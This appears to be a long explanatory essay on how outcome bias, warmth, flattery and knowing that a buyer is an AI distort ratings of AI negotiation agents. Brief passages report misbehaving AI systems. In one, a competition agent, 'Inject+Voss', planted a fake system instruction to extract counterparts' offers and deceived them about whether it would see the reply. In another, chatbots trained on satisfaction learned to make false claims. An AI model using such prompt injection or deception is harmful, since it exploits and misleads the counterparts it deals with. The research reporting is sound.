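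AI judges can also defer to earlier verdicts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges examined the same database transfer and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One judge, which had also seen a false pre-screening verdict attributed to an expert, scored the work 0.70 and failed it. The other scored it 0.99. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that earlier scores can easily end up in a judge's input, for instance as a label that a previous step attached to the text, and concludes that these scores compromise the judge's independence.

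### Hiding results and scores

Telling raters to ignore the result is unlikely to be enough, since most of Baron and Hershey's students already agreed that they should ignore it, yet it still affected their ratings. Controlling what raters know and when they learn it is more reliable.

Keeping test scores from raters is the easiest remedy and loses no information about conduct. The company can give the 40 agents code numbers, hide the names of the models, and remove earlier scores from anything an AI judge reads. It can also collect the ratings first and then run the cooperation test on unchanged copies of the agents, so no scores exist to leak. This order suits agents that stay the same between negotiations. If an agent learns from them, the company should save a copy before the first negotiation and test that copy. None of this helps with the test that predicts only prices, because its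 .20 doesn't depend on anyone knowing the scores.

The company can ask for ratings before the result is known. For example, sellers could answer the questions about honesty and procedure after the third exchange of offers, and again once the deal is done. The questionnaire should not pass through the agent, because advance notice of a rating might make the agent behave better. Later changes in the market can't affect an early rating, but the final price still can to some extent, because a seller who has received offers of $58 and $60 can guess where the price is heading.

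Early ratings also miss whatever is still hidden, as they did with the misleading chatbot, so the company should keep the first set of answers and add a second set after checking the records. The second set should cover only what later evidence can show, such as whether the rival quote was real and whether the company paid on time.

Researchers can hide the result from observers by cutting the transcript well before the last offer, since a later cut would make the price obvious. But agents can also misbehave at the end, for example by accepting $70 and then confirming $65. A second group of observers could read only the ending, with the amounts replaced by letters. They would see that the agent accepted price A and then confirmed the lower price B, without knowing whether either was a good price for the seller.

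Researchers can measure outcome bias by assigning results at random. They can give observers the same complete transcript with one of two endings, in which the market price rises to $80 or falls to $50 a week after the deal. The agent's conduct is identical, so any difference in the honesty ratings is due to the result. About 45 observers per ending would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.6 standard deviations, the size of the gap in the bypass case. The result may affect sellers more strongly than observers, who have no money at stake.

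With sellers, researchers could follow the deal with a lottery that adds or subtracts a few dollars a chair. Even if the lottery doubled the variance in what sellers received, the useless test's correlation with the ratings would fall only from .20 to .18, and the real test's would fall by the same amount. The lottery is more useful for measuring how strongly money affects the ratings, provided sellers react to lottery money as they do to the price. They may not, because they would know the agent had no part in the draw. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the random draw until the end of the experiment, but a company that misled its real suppliers this way would be acting in bad faith.

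## Politeness, warmth and fluent language

Observers who never learn the price still read everything the agent wrote, so its wording can affect their ratings. For example, two purchasing agents might both refuse to pay more than $62 a chair. One thanks the seller for being patient, sympathises about the busy season and explains its refusal in three graceful sentences. The other writes "62, final offer". If observers give the first agent a 6 for fairness and the second a 4, the difference comes from the wording, since both agents held to the same limit.

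Good manners help human negotiators too, but the problem is worse with language models. Developers train them partly on human approval, so a pleasant style is common whether or not the models deal fairly.

### Training on approval

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. People then read pairs of answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer in each pair. The developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. This training uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that can turn sellers' choices between agents into scores. The developers then adjust the original model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

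The choices don't record why people preferred an answer, so a reward model can pick up anything the preferred answers happen to share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection that developers have used to train many reward models. When only one answer was laid out as a list, people chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time.

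Reward models can exaggerate such tendencies or even reverse people's preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers so that one version was, for example, longer or more flattering but otherwise much the same. Across five such features, having more of the feature correlated −.12 on average with people's choices and +.36 with a reward model's. A language model trained to score well on that reward model would learn habits that people mildly dislike.

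Courtesy can help a seller judge whether a human buyer is honest. Suppose 10 of every 100 buyers invent a quote from a rival seller, and 80 per cent of the honest buyers are courteous but only 40 per cent of the liars are. Then 4 of the 76 courteous buyers are liars, so a courteous buyer is about half as likely to lie as the average buyer. But if training makes 95 per cent of both honest and lying AI agents courteous, the seller can't use courtesy to judge their honesty.

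How much this harms a validation study depends on whether the agents differ in style. If all 40 purchasing agents write equally pleasantly, style can't make a useless test look valid, but it may still push every rating towards 7 and leave little room to separate the honest agents from the rest. If some agents are warmer than others, a test that rewards warmth can look valid, as in the earlier example of a test that correlated only with style.

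Training an AI agent for human approval can change its conduct as well as its style. Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots on customers' immediate satisfaction, and the chatbots learned to make false claims about products. In such cases, the same training makes an agent more pleasant and less honest, so ratings that reward a pleasant manner would favour the worse agent.

### The warm and cold phone salesmen

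*The Effect of Virtual Agent Warmth on Human-Agent Negotiation* (Prajod, Al Owayyed and colleagues, 2019), an experiment from Delft University of Technology, separates the effect of an agent's manner from that of its offers, though it predates today's language models. In it, 252 online workers bargained with an animated salesman over a phone's price, warranty and service contract. Half met a warm version, which smiled, made open gestures, looked straight at the customer and wore blue. The other half met a cold version with a neutral face, hands close to its body, a wandering gaze and dull clothes. Both versions made the same six offers in the same order, whatever the customer proposed.

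Customers reached a deal with the warm salesman 95 times out of 126 and with the cold one 86 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The terms of the deals didn't differ reliably either. But customers of the warm salesman were more satisfied with the outcome (5.5 against 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 9) and more willing to deal with him again (5.6 against 4.8).

Fairness ratings differed less, at 5.5 against 5.1, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so warmth may have no effect on fairness ratings or an effect as large as the one on satisfaction.

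In a pilot study, 16 people rated the warm salesman as friendlier and more sincere than the cold one but hardly more trustworthy (6.8 against 6.6). Perhaps people judge trustworthiness separately from warmth, at least when nothing has happened to test their trust, but a sample of 16 friends, relatives and fellow students is weak evidence.

The two salesmen differed in conduct as well as manner. During the small talk before the bargaining, the warm one asked customers questions and gave them plenty of chances to answer, while the cold one did most of the talking. Letting the other side speak is part of fair procedure, so some of the extra satisfaction may have been a response to conduct, even though none of this talk affected the offers.

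### The MIT negotiation competition

The largest collection of evidence on warm AI negotiators comes from an online competition that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT held in February 2025. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote prompts for agents that negotiated against each other. In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table in about 64,000 negotiations. In the final, 197 agents negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a used chair. Each agent met every other in both roles, for a total of about 116,000 negotiations in the final.

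Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the differences between them came from the prompts. The organisers told the model to pretend it had known nothing about negotiation before reading an entrant's advice.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) quotes some of that advice. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was told to use "ruthless tactics" and to care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all else, and then to use what it learned from listening "to get every drop of value you can out of this deal", so it would be a mistake to read its sympathy as a sign that it had been told to be generous. It did well on deals, value for itself, joint value and its counterparts' subjective value.

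To measure warmth, the organisers had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 on how strongly it emphasised being friendly and understanding. GPT-4.5 scored dominance separately, since a prompt can emphasise both. One of the researchers scored a fifth of the prompts by hand, and their warmth scores agreed well with GPT-4.5's (an intraclass correlation of .78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

These scores describe what the entrants asked for in their prompts, though agents with warmer prompts did express thanks more, ask more questions and use more positive words. A more serious weakness is that the scoring instructions listed advice on raising the counterpart's subjective value as an example of warmth. Subjective value was also one of the outcomes that warmth was supposed to predict, so part of that relationship comes from how warmth was scored.

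Warm agents reached more deals in all four exercises. The table shows how much more or less value an agent claimed for itself if its prompt scored 80 for warmth instead of 20, with dominance held constant.

| Exercise | Average claimed | Change over all negotiations | Change when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | $37 | +$7 | −$7 |
| Used chair | $28 | +$4 | −$1 (not significant) |
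| Employment contract | 1,634 points | +134 points | −40 points |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +271 points | −107 points |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached deals more often, and an agent without a deal got nothing for the furniture and only 500 points for a contract. When warm agents did reach a deal, they usually got slightly less from it than colder agents did. Warmth may have made them concede more, but their average may also be lower because they closed some difficult, barely profitable deals that colder agents lost.

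The ratings also depended on whether the negotiation ended in a deal. After each negotiation, the counterpart agent completed the Subjective Value Inventory. In the chair exercise, 60 extra points of warmth were associated with about 0.3 more points of subjective value on the 7-point scale, and the increase was at least as large in the other exercises. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, the increase was never more than about 0.03 points. Counterparts who got a deal on the chair gave ratings of about 5.7, with very little variation, and the averages imply that those without a deal gave about 3.4. The competition is therefore good evidence that warm agents reach more deals, but almost no evidence that counterparts rewarded warmth for its own sake.

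Curhan explains in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth helped agents keep their counterparts engaged, but adds that it may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. For example, a seller who must empty a warehouse by Friday will put up with a rude agent. The seller could then agree to the same deal at the same price as with a polite agent, but give the rude agent a lower rating.

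Research on people is divided. Vaccaro and Curhan cite a 2019 study by Jeong and colleagues in which communicating warmly led to worse economic results in bargaining over a fixed amount. They also cite an earlier study by Kopelman and colleagues in which displays of positive emotion made deals and concessions more likely. Jeong's finding resembles the competition's results once agents had a deal, and Kopelman's finding about deals resembles the overall results.

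The raters in the competition were models, so the organisers checked whether a model's ratings resemble people's. They had a model read transcripts of negotiations that involved people and fill in the inventory as each person would have. Across 228 cases, the model's ratings correlated fairly well with the person's own (.58). But a rater who considered only whether there was a deal, and at what price, could produce much of that correlation, so it doesn't establish that people and models react to kindness in the same way.

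One agent's results show that a low rating can follow bad conduct. "Inject+Voss" used a message that looked like a system instruction to ask its counterparts for their offers, from opening to final. It told them it would not see the reply, then used the reply against them. It claimed a great deal of value and ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for counterpart subjective value. The counterparts may have been reacting to the trick, or just to the terms they ended up with.

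### Five ways to please a reader

People often use "tone" as a single label for at least five different things an agent can add to the same offer of $62.

| Cue | What the agent adds |
|---|---|
| Politeness | "Thank you for replying so quickly." |
| Warmth | "Having to clear a warehouse by Friday sounds stressful." |
| Fluency | The same reasons, in smoother and better-ordered sentences |
| Length | Two more paragraphs that repeat the reasons |
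| Flattery | "You obviously know this market better than anyone." |

Politeness is easier to count than warmth or fluency. In the MIT competition, agents that expressed more gratitude reached more deals and left their counterparts with higher subjective value. But an agent has more reason to say thank you when its counterpart is making concessions, so the gratitude may be partly a result of successful negotiations as well as a cause.

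Warmth, unlike politeness, responds to the other person's situation. The Delft salesman and the competition suggest that warmth keeps people content or engaged. In a human buyer, sympathy might also indicate a considerate character. Vaccaro and Curhan caution that the warmth an AI agent displays need not reflect a stable disposition, and a company can change that warmth with one line in the prompt.

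Bharadwaj and colleagues compared how people and language models judge flattery. They wrote 100 questions that each expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For each question, they paired a plain answer with one that effusively praised the questioner. Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the flattering answer about half the time. Three language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferred it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

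These judges are no longer current, and newer ones may do better. The people in the experiment read compliments addressed to somebody else, and a seller whom the agent praises for shrewd bargaining may react differently from a stranger who reads the praise in a transcript. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how observers will react than to how counterparts will.

The automated judges favored long answers more than people did. They also favored vague answers more, meaning those with many broad statements and few specific ones. The four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness. This could matter a great deal in a negotiation, where an agent might answer a question about rival quotes with "we are always exploring a range of options." That answer isn't a lie, but it gives the seller no information, and a judge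 that favors vague answers might well rate the agent as forthcoming.

People liked answers in list form about as much as the reward models did. This preference is hard to call a mistake, because a list of terms may be easier to use than a paragraph.

Fluency is the hardest of the five to isolate, because clumsy sentences often also omit information. The closest feature in the study was jargon, which makes an answer sound expert without making it more useful. Reward models again disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. Fluency probably adds little to the differences among the company's 40 agents, since current models all write smoothly. It could matter more when raters compare an agent with a human buyer who types in a hurry.

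### The case for counting courtesy

One can reasonably argue that none of this contaminates the ratings. Being courteous to people is part of treating them well, and a seller who has to read curt, dismissive messages all afternoon is worse off. Listening is part of fair procedure. In the MIT results, warmth also led to more agreements, which normally benefit both sides. On this view, a rating that ignored courtesy would be deficient, because it would leave out part of what sellers mean by cooperation.

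The argument holds for some courteous acts. An agent that asks which delivery date would suit the seller, and then proposes that date, shows regard for the seller's interests. An agent that warns the seller early that the answer will be no saves them a day's work. Both acts would be considerate even if the agent worded them bluntly.

The case for counting courtesy as cooperation is much weaker when the courtesy consists only of words. One way to identify such courtesy is to delete a phrase and see whether the seller would then know less or have fewer choices. Deleting "would Thursday be easier for you?" removes a chance to ask for Thursday, while deleting "I truly value our partnership" changes nothing the seller could act on. Insults are an exception, and it seems reasonable to count them as bad conduct because they can hurt even when they carry no information.

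Language models can also produce pleasant words with almost no effort. A tired human buyer has to make an effort to stay patient with a difficult seller, and the seller values the patience in part because of that effort. Sellers may still enjoy an agent's politeness, and a company that wants happy suppliers has good reason to measure their enjoyment. But it should report that rating separately, under a heading such as "pleasantness", so that a high score there can't make up for an invented quote.

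### A test with transcripts

Researchers can find out how much of a rating reflects tone by writing pairs of test transcripts. In both transcripts of the first pair, the agent offers $55, then $60, then $62, truthfully says that it has no other quote, and declines to go higher. In one transcript it writes warmly, and in the other it uses as few words as it can without being insulting.

In the second pair, both agents write warmly and make the same three offers. One truthfully says it has no other quote, while the other invents one for $58. The seller accepts $62 in every version, so the price can't explain any difference in the ratings. The observers also need the company's records to know about the lie.

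Each observer reads one transcript and answers two questions, one about honesty and one about cooperation in general. Both agents in the first pair should get the same honesty score, because courtesy doesn't make a statement more true. If the warm agent scores higher on honesty, its tone has biased the rating. A modestly higher score for the warm agent on general cooperation is defensible, because an observer may consider courtesy part of cooperation.

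The second pair shows whether that advantage is modest. Suppose the warm, honest agent averages 6.0 for cooperation, the curt, honest one 5.0, and the warm liar 5.5. Tone then changes the rating by a full point and honesty by only half a point, so the liar ranks above an honest agent whose only fault was writing short messages. Few people who value courtesy would want that ranking. If the curt agent averaged 5.8 and the liar 3.0, they and their critics could use the same ratings with little disagreement.

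In the Delft experiment, warmth raised satisfaction by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. Researchers would need about 175 observers per transcript to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and more to detect a smaller effect on fairness.

The honest agent in the second pair should not explain itself at greater length than the liar. Cohen and colleagues had participants deal with AI agents that sometimes showed part of their reasoning, and found that showing it lowered ratings of the agent's truthfulness, whether the stakes were high or low. Their groups were small, so the finding is tentative. Seeing an agent's reasoning may remind people that it has motives. If so, making the honest agent more open than the liar could lower its honesty rating and obscure how observers respond to the lie.

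### Taking the style out

The most obvious remedy is to rewrite every transcript in neutral wording before observers see it. A language model can reduce each message to its offers, claims, reasons and questions. For example, "Thank you so much for your patience! I'm afraid we really can't go beyond $62" becomes "The buyer declines to pay more than $62." The seller's messages need rewriting too, because a reply such as "you're very kind" reveals the agent's tone.

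Rewriting a transcript in neutral language can remove conduct along with tone. An apology for a broken promise acknowledges the breach, but a neutral version may drop it as padding. A threat made in a friendly voice may be rewritten as plain information. Hedges need especially careful handling. If an agent wrote "I think we may have a lower quote somewhere" and the rewritten version says that the buyer has a lower quote, the rewrite has turned honest uncertainty into a lie. To catch such errors, coders should list the offers, claims and promises in a sample of transcripts before and after rewriting, and the two lists should match.

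The rewriting model can also leave its own traces. To control for this, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model add the feature, such as extra length, and then remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other, so any quirks of machine writing appeared in both. A company could similarly pass every transcript through the same rewriter, including the ones that already sound neutral.

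Rewriting the messages after the bargaining is too late for sellers, who have already read the originals. The company could have the rewriter edit each message before the seller reads it, but that might change the bargaining. If warmth keeps sellers negotiating, agents that depend on it would lose deals they would normally make, and the study would no longer be about the agents the company uses.

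A stricter remedy is to show observers only the sequence of offers, which removes style completely. It would correctly treat the two Delft salesmen as equals. Researchers may not need raters for this. *LLM Rationalis?* fits a curve to each negotiator's concessions and derives measures of their timing and of the negotiator's rigidity. In its comparison of people with four language models, the people adapted smoothly to the situation, while the models opened at the extremes of the possible range and their behavior varied little with who had the stronger position.

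But the numbers leave out nearly everything worth asking sellers about. The honest agent and the liar in the second pair of transcripts both offer $55, $60 and $62, so they would get identical scores. An agent that made the same offers but refused to answer questions would get that score too. Offers are useful as a separate measure of whether an agent concedes, but they can't replace a judgment of good faith.

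The third remedy leaves the transcripts alone and corrects the ratings. Researchers measure each agent's style, for example by counting its words, its thank-yous and its positive expressions, and then subtract the part of the rating that these measures predict. The difficulty is that considerate agents may also write warmly. Suppose that style and conduct correlate .5 across agents, and that

rating = .6 × conduct + .4 × style + error

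where the ratings, conduct and style each have a variance of 1. One cooperation test correlates .5 with conduct and has no other connection with style. Another correlates .75 with style and has no other connection with conduct. Their correlations would be as follows.

| | Test of conduct | Test of style |
|---|---|---|
| With conduct itself | .50 | .38 |
| With the ratings as given | .40 | .53 |
| With the ratings after removing style | .32 | 0 |

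The company would choose the wrong test if it used the original ratings. Correcting them would lead it to the right test, but it would underestimate both tests, because the correction also removes whatever good conduct goes along with warmth. A correction that used the number of questions as a measure of style would remove even more good conduct, since asking sellers what they need is one of the better things an agent can do.

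The calculation also assumes that style is measured perfectly and has a linear effect. Vaccaro and Curhan note that raising an agent's warmth setting from 60 to 70 may not change its behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80. Corrections can also overshoot. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to penalise all five features, the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent on average. Disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent, because the original models' ratings already favoured flattery less than people's did.

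The company might avoid much of this by giving all 40 agents the same instruction about tone before the study. Models can follow the same instruction differently, so the company would still need to check a sample of messages. It would also have to keep the instruction when the agents go to work, because the ratings would be weak evidence of how sellers respond to the same agents in another tone.

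## Knowing that the agent is an AI

Two purchasing agents could make the same offers in the same tone and still get different ratings if the seller believes that one of them is a person. This effect comes from what the seller believes about the buyer, so editing the messages can't remove it.

One reason is that people expect less of an AI. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) summarises a study by Hertel and Sondern (2025) in which people imagined negotiating over a job. They expected less trust and lower subjective value with an AI than with a human, even when the AI had an avatar. A seller who expects poor treatment may mistake a truthful refusal for a trick.

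People also see less intention behind an AI's actions than behind a person's. Garvey et al. (2022) found that customers responded better to a disappointing offer when it came from an AI, but better to a pleasantly surprising one when it came from a person. Customers saw the AI as having weaker intentions, so its bad offers seemed less selfish and its good ones less kind.

Finally, a low rating doesn't threaten an AI's livelihood. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review experiments in which people felt less guilt about exploiting machines and less obligation to return their cooperation. A seller may similarly feel less guilt about giving an agent an undeserved 2.

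These reasons can have opposite effects. Low expectations could make a seller resent an offer of $62 from an AI, while doubts about its intentions could make the seller more forgiving of the same offer.

### Human players presented as AI

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence on bargaining. It analysed the decisions of 2,234 people in the United States who played online in groups of three. All the players were human, but each player's screen labelled the other two as Human or AI. Players didn't know how they were labelled on the others' screens.

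Groups and labels stayed the same for ten rounds. In each round, the players had up to two minutes to divide 12 points by choosing a split on a grid, without exchanging messages. A split became final once at least two players had held it for ten seconds, so two of them could leave the third with nothing. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero. One randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

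The table compares the two labels in groups that contained both.

| | Presented as human | Presented as AI |
|---|---|---|
| First offer from a player presented as human | 3.33 points | 2.39 points |
| First offer from a player presented as AI | 3.23 points | 2.58 points |
| Rounds in which the player joined the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the agreement | £1.00 | £0.87 |
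| Average earnings over all rounds | £0.88 | £0.73 |

The first offers are from players who faced one opponent presented as AI and one who wasn't. Overall, players presented as AI earned about 18 per cent less, a gap of 0.44 standard deviations. Roughly 71 per cent of the gap came from worse terms, and the rest from being excluded from agreements. Even when all three players accepted the split, those presented as AI earned about 12 pence less. The gap didn't clearly shrink over the ten rounds, even though by the end the players had seen plenty of one another's conduct.

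Some groups read that the AI players were independent agents, and others that people had delegated their decisions to them. The delegate description made little difference to the gap in earnings, which was £0.160 a round for independent agents and £0.148 for delegates. After adjustment, the estimated reduction in the gap was less than a penny, but the confidence interval ranges from closing about half the gap to widening it by nearly as much.

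Godazgar and colleagues measured how people treat a supposed AI, which may differ from how they would judge it, because players weren't asked to rate one another. Players averaged 3.8 on a six-point scale when asked whether they had changed their strategy because of the labels. If sellers also make harsher demands of an AI, the agent's replies and the final price will change too, so the sellers will be rating different conduct from what a human buyer would have shown them.

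### An AI that earns for someone else

At the University of Osaka, Fu and colleagues varied whether anyone could receive the AI's earnings. Their 78 participants bargained over 100 points, taking turns to make up to three offers, and the points lost value with delay. A third of the participants faced other people, a third faced GPT-5.4 with its points going to nobody, and a third faced GPT-5.4 under a payment rule that could give an AI's earnings to another participant.

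People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to a human, 38.2 to the AI that earned for nobody, and 38.3 to the AI that might earn for a person. They were therefore not noticeably more generous to the AI when a person might benefit.

It did seem to affect which offers they accepted. People accepted 85.3 per cent of offers below 50 points from humans and 86.0 per cent from the AI that earned for nobody, but 97.6 per cent from the AI when a person might benefit. GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers, so the two groups that faced it were responding to almost the same behaviour.

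This result should be read with some caution. Each group had only 26 people, and each person responded to about five opening offers, so the responses weren't independent. Fu and colleagues told participants that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, but didn't say outright that the AI's points could go to somebody else. Some people may therefore have accepted offers in the hope that the points would come back to them.

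### Judgments of the same conduct

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) comes closer to measuring ratings. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in Britain how socially appropriate it was to give away each possible share of £10. Half read that a person had made the decision, and half that a person had delegated it to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so their ratings reflect what they thought other people would say.

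Both groups considered an even split the most appropriate. But on a scale from −1 to 1, they rated an even split 0.20 lower when the model had chosen it, and a gift of £4 0.21 lower. The gap narrowed to 0.10 for a gift of £7, and there was no clear difference from £8 upwards.

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five economic games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player, who still received the money. In a game of trust, 74 per cent trusted a human decision-maker and 62 per cent trusted ChatGPT. The ratings differed less. On a 0-to-4 scale for trustworthiness and cooperation, humans averaged 2.25 and the AI 2.08, a gap of about 0.17 standard deviations. Here too, people trusted the AI less and rated it lower even though it was acting for a real person.

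Human and AI labels also affect judgments outside bargaining. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) asked 556 people in 2025 which of two passages better matched a given style. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one story in 99 styles, and the other was a version by GPT-4, a model from 2023. Participants picked GPT-4's version 55.3 per cent of the time without labels, 47.8 per cent with correct labels and 61.5 per cent with swapped labels, a difference of 13.7 percentage points between correct and swapped labels.

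Some of the human raters may have deferred to Queneau, since the human label included his name. Thirteen AI models that did the same task shifted even more, by 34.3 points, and they still showed a similar bias when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". A company that uses a language model to rate its agents therefore has even more reason to control the label than one that uses people.

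Knowing that an agent is an AI affects some ratings more than others. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 146 studies in which human and artificial partners performed equally well. People rated the artificial partners 0.46 standard deviations less competent and 0.35 less likeable. Trust differed by only 0.11, which could be due to chance, and satisfaction was about the same. When people and their partners had opposed interests, people were more satisfied with artificial partners. The studies date from 2003 to 2024, and many used robots or scripted characters, so these averages may not hold for current language models.

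An AI's good conduct can also make up for people knowing that it is an AI. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people exchanged messages with a partner and then chose whether to cooperate, in a game where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI. They rated an AI designed to balance its own interest with the common one as fairer than human partners, by 0.86 standard deviations, and cooperated with it about as often. However, the AI didn't behave identically to the humans, since it only occasionally broke its promises to cooperate and people often broke theirs.

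People also rated an AI that always kept its promises as more trustworthy than humans, but cooperated with it less than with humans. So the low offers in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment don't necessarily mean the players would have given low ratings.

### When the label distorts a validation study

If knowing that the buyer is an AI lowers the rating of each of the company's 40 agents by half a point, the validity coefficient doesn't change. A correlation depends on how far each agent's rating is from the average, and the average also drops by half a point. The only exception would be agents already near the bottom of the scale, because their ratings have little room to fall.

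An uneven penalty is more harmful, as four imaginary agents can show.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D | Correlation with conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating that the conduct deserves | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Every agent loses 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.00 |
| Only C and D lose 1.5, because they sound like machines | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | .80 |

In the last row, agent C ranks below agent B although C behaved better. Validating cooperation tests against these ratings would therefore overrate a test that happened to favour human-sounding agents and underrate one that favoured stiff but honest agents.

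Some evidence suggests that the penalty depends on how human an agent seems. Zhou and colleagues found that people rated artificial partners as clearly less likeable and less competent when they looked different from the human partners, but not when their appearances matched. According to the University of Kentucky's *AI bot vs live agent*, people respond better to a good offer from a robot with a humanlike face and body because they credit it with stronger intentions. Both findings concern appearance, so a humanlike writing style may not have the same effect.

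The label could also make ratings less sensitive to conduct. If sellers blame an AI less for a mean offer and credit it less for a generous one, as Garvey et al.'s customers did, good and bad agents would get more similar ratings. Suppose this lowers the weight of conduct in a rating from .6 to .4, and other influences make up the difference. A test that correlates .5 with conduct would then correlate .2 with the ratings instead of .3, even if the average rating stayed the same.

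Raters also differ in how they respond to AI. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, players under 30 made first offers that were 0.86 points higher to human opponents, while the difference was 0.47 points among players aged 50 or over. Dvorak and colleagues likewise found a smaller loss among older people and those with a better opinion of AI. These differences mostly add noise if the company assigns sellers at random, but an agent that deals mainly with young sellers could get lower ratings for the same conduct.

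Even a constant penalty can lower the correlation between the test and the ratings once the study includes human buyers. In a hypothetical study of 20 AI agents and 20 people, the AI agents score one standard deviation higher on the test because they are more cooperative. The test correlates .40 with the ratings within each group and predicts the difference between the groups equally well. Over all 40 buyers, the correlation would be .44 without a penalty. If raters marked every AI agent down by half a standard deviation, it would fall to .33. The students who rated their Hanabi partners just after learning which were human may have applied a penalty of this kind.

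### Hiding or disclosing the label

The obvious remedy seems to be not telling participants whether the agent is an AI. In Dvorak and colleagues' study, participants who didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding treated the other player about as well as they treated a known human. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment without saying who was an AI, and their main results stayed the same. In both cases, the researchers withheld this information without lying to participants.

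Sellers who receive messages will still guess whether the agent is an AI, though. In Dvorak and colleagues' study, a separate group of 647 people could tell human and AI decisions apart only when they also saw written reasons, and a purchasing agent writes a great deal. Hiding the label could therefore create the unevenness that the company wants to avoid, because agents that sound human might escape the penalty while others do not, as in the last row of the table.

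Telling sellers that the agent is a person would reduce the guessing, but it is plain deception. Researchers have done this in laboratories. In a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, which Yasseri and colleagues describe, people played repeatedly with a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew they were bots. The researchers could make this comparison because they varied the partner's real identity and stated identity separately.

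Godazgar and colleagues used the opposite deception, telling players they were dealing with AIs when they were not, and explained everything afterwards. Of the players, 9.2 per cent said they had doubted that the supposed AIs were real. A company that lied to its suppliers would risk more serious consequences than doubt. If a seller asked whether the buyer was human, the agent would have to lie or dodge the question, so its honesty rating would partly reflect the researchers' instructions.

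Hiding the labels also makes the study less realistic if sellers will know they are dealing with an AI in real use. It is better to tell every seller, in the same words and before the first offer, that the buyer is an AI acting for the company. Ratings will still carry a penalty for being an AI, but the penalty will be more even. For observers and AI judges, the company can replace the names in the transcripts with "buyer" and "seller" without saying whether either is an AI. This avoids lying to observers, though some will still guess.

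Disclosing that the buyer is an AI doesn't guarantee that every agent's ratings fall by the same amount, so the penalty is worth measuring. Vaccaro and Curhan propose having an agent with a constant persona deal with both humans and other AI agents, to test whether its warmth wins as much trust from the humans as from the AIs. To measure the label's effect, the company would need to vary what observers believe about the buyer rather than who the buyer deals with. It would write a human-sounding version and a stiff version of one negotiation, with identical offers and claims, and randomly tell observers that the buyer was a person or an AI. The penalty is uneven if the label lowers ratings of one version more than the other.

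This takes many observers. Detecting a uniform penalty of 0.2 standard deviations requires nearly 400 observers per label, and detecting a difference of that size between two penalties requires nearly 800 for each of the four combinations. Researchers would also need to debrief the observers, since some would have read a false label. An easier check is to have independent coders score how human each of the 40 agents sounds, and see whether the cooperation test still predicts the ratings among agents with similar scores.

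## Disagreement between raters

Two sellers can rate the same purchasing agent very differently, even when every seller knows that the buyer is an AI. Suppose one gives it a 6 for fairness and the other gives it a 3. The second seller may be a harsh rater who never gives anyone more than a 4, or may have answered carelessly and would pick a 5 tomorrow. The agent may have treated the two sellers differently, answering the first one's questions and stalling the second. Or the second seller may have lost money on the deal, or may think that only an even split is fair, while the first accepts the going rate.

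These causes need different remedies. The company can correct for severity if the same people rate several agents, and averaging the ratings reduces the effect of careless errors. But if the agent did stall one seller, that seller's low rating reflects the agent's behavior, and averaging would partly hide it. Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of the raters' interests when all the raters are on the same side of the deal.

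### Splitting up twelve ratings

A small example shows how researchers separate some of these causes. Three agents each negotiate with the same two sellers, one selling chairs and the other desks. Two observers read all six transcripts and rate the agent's fairness in each from 1 to 7.

| | Observer 1, chairs | Observer 1, desks | Observer 2, chairs | Observer 2, desks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
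| Agent A | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Agent C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

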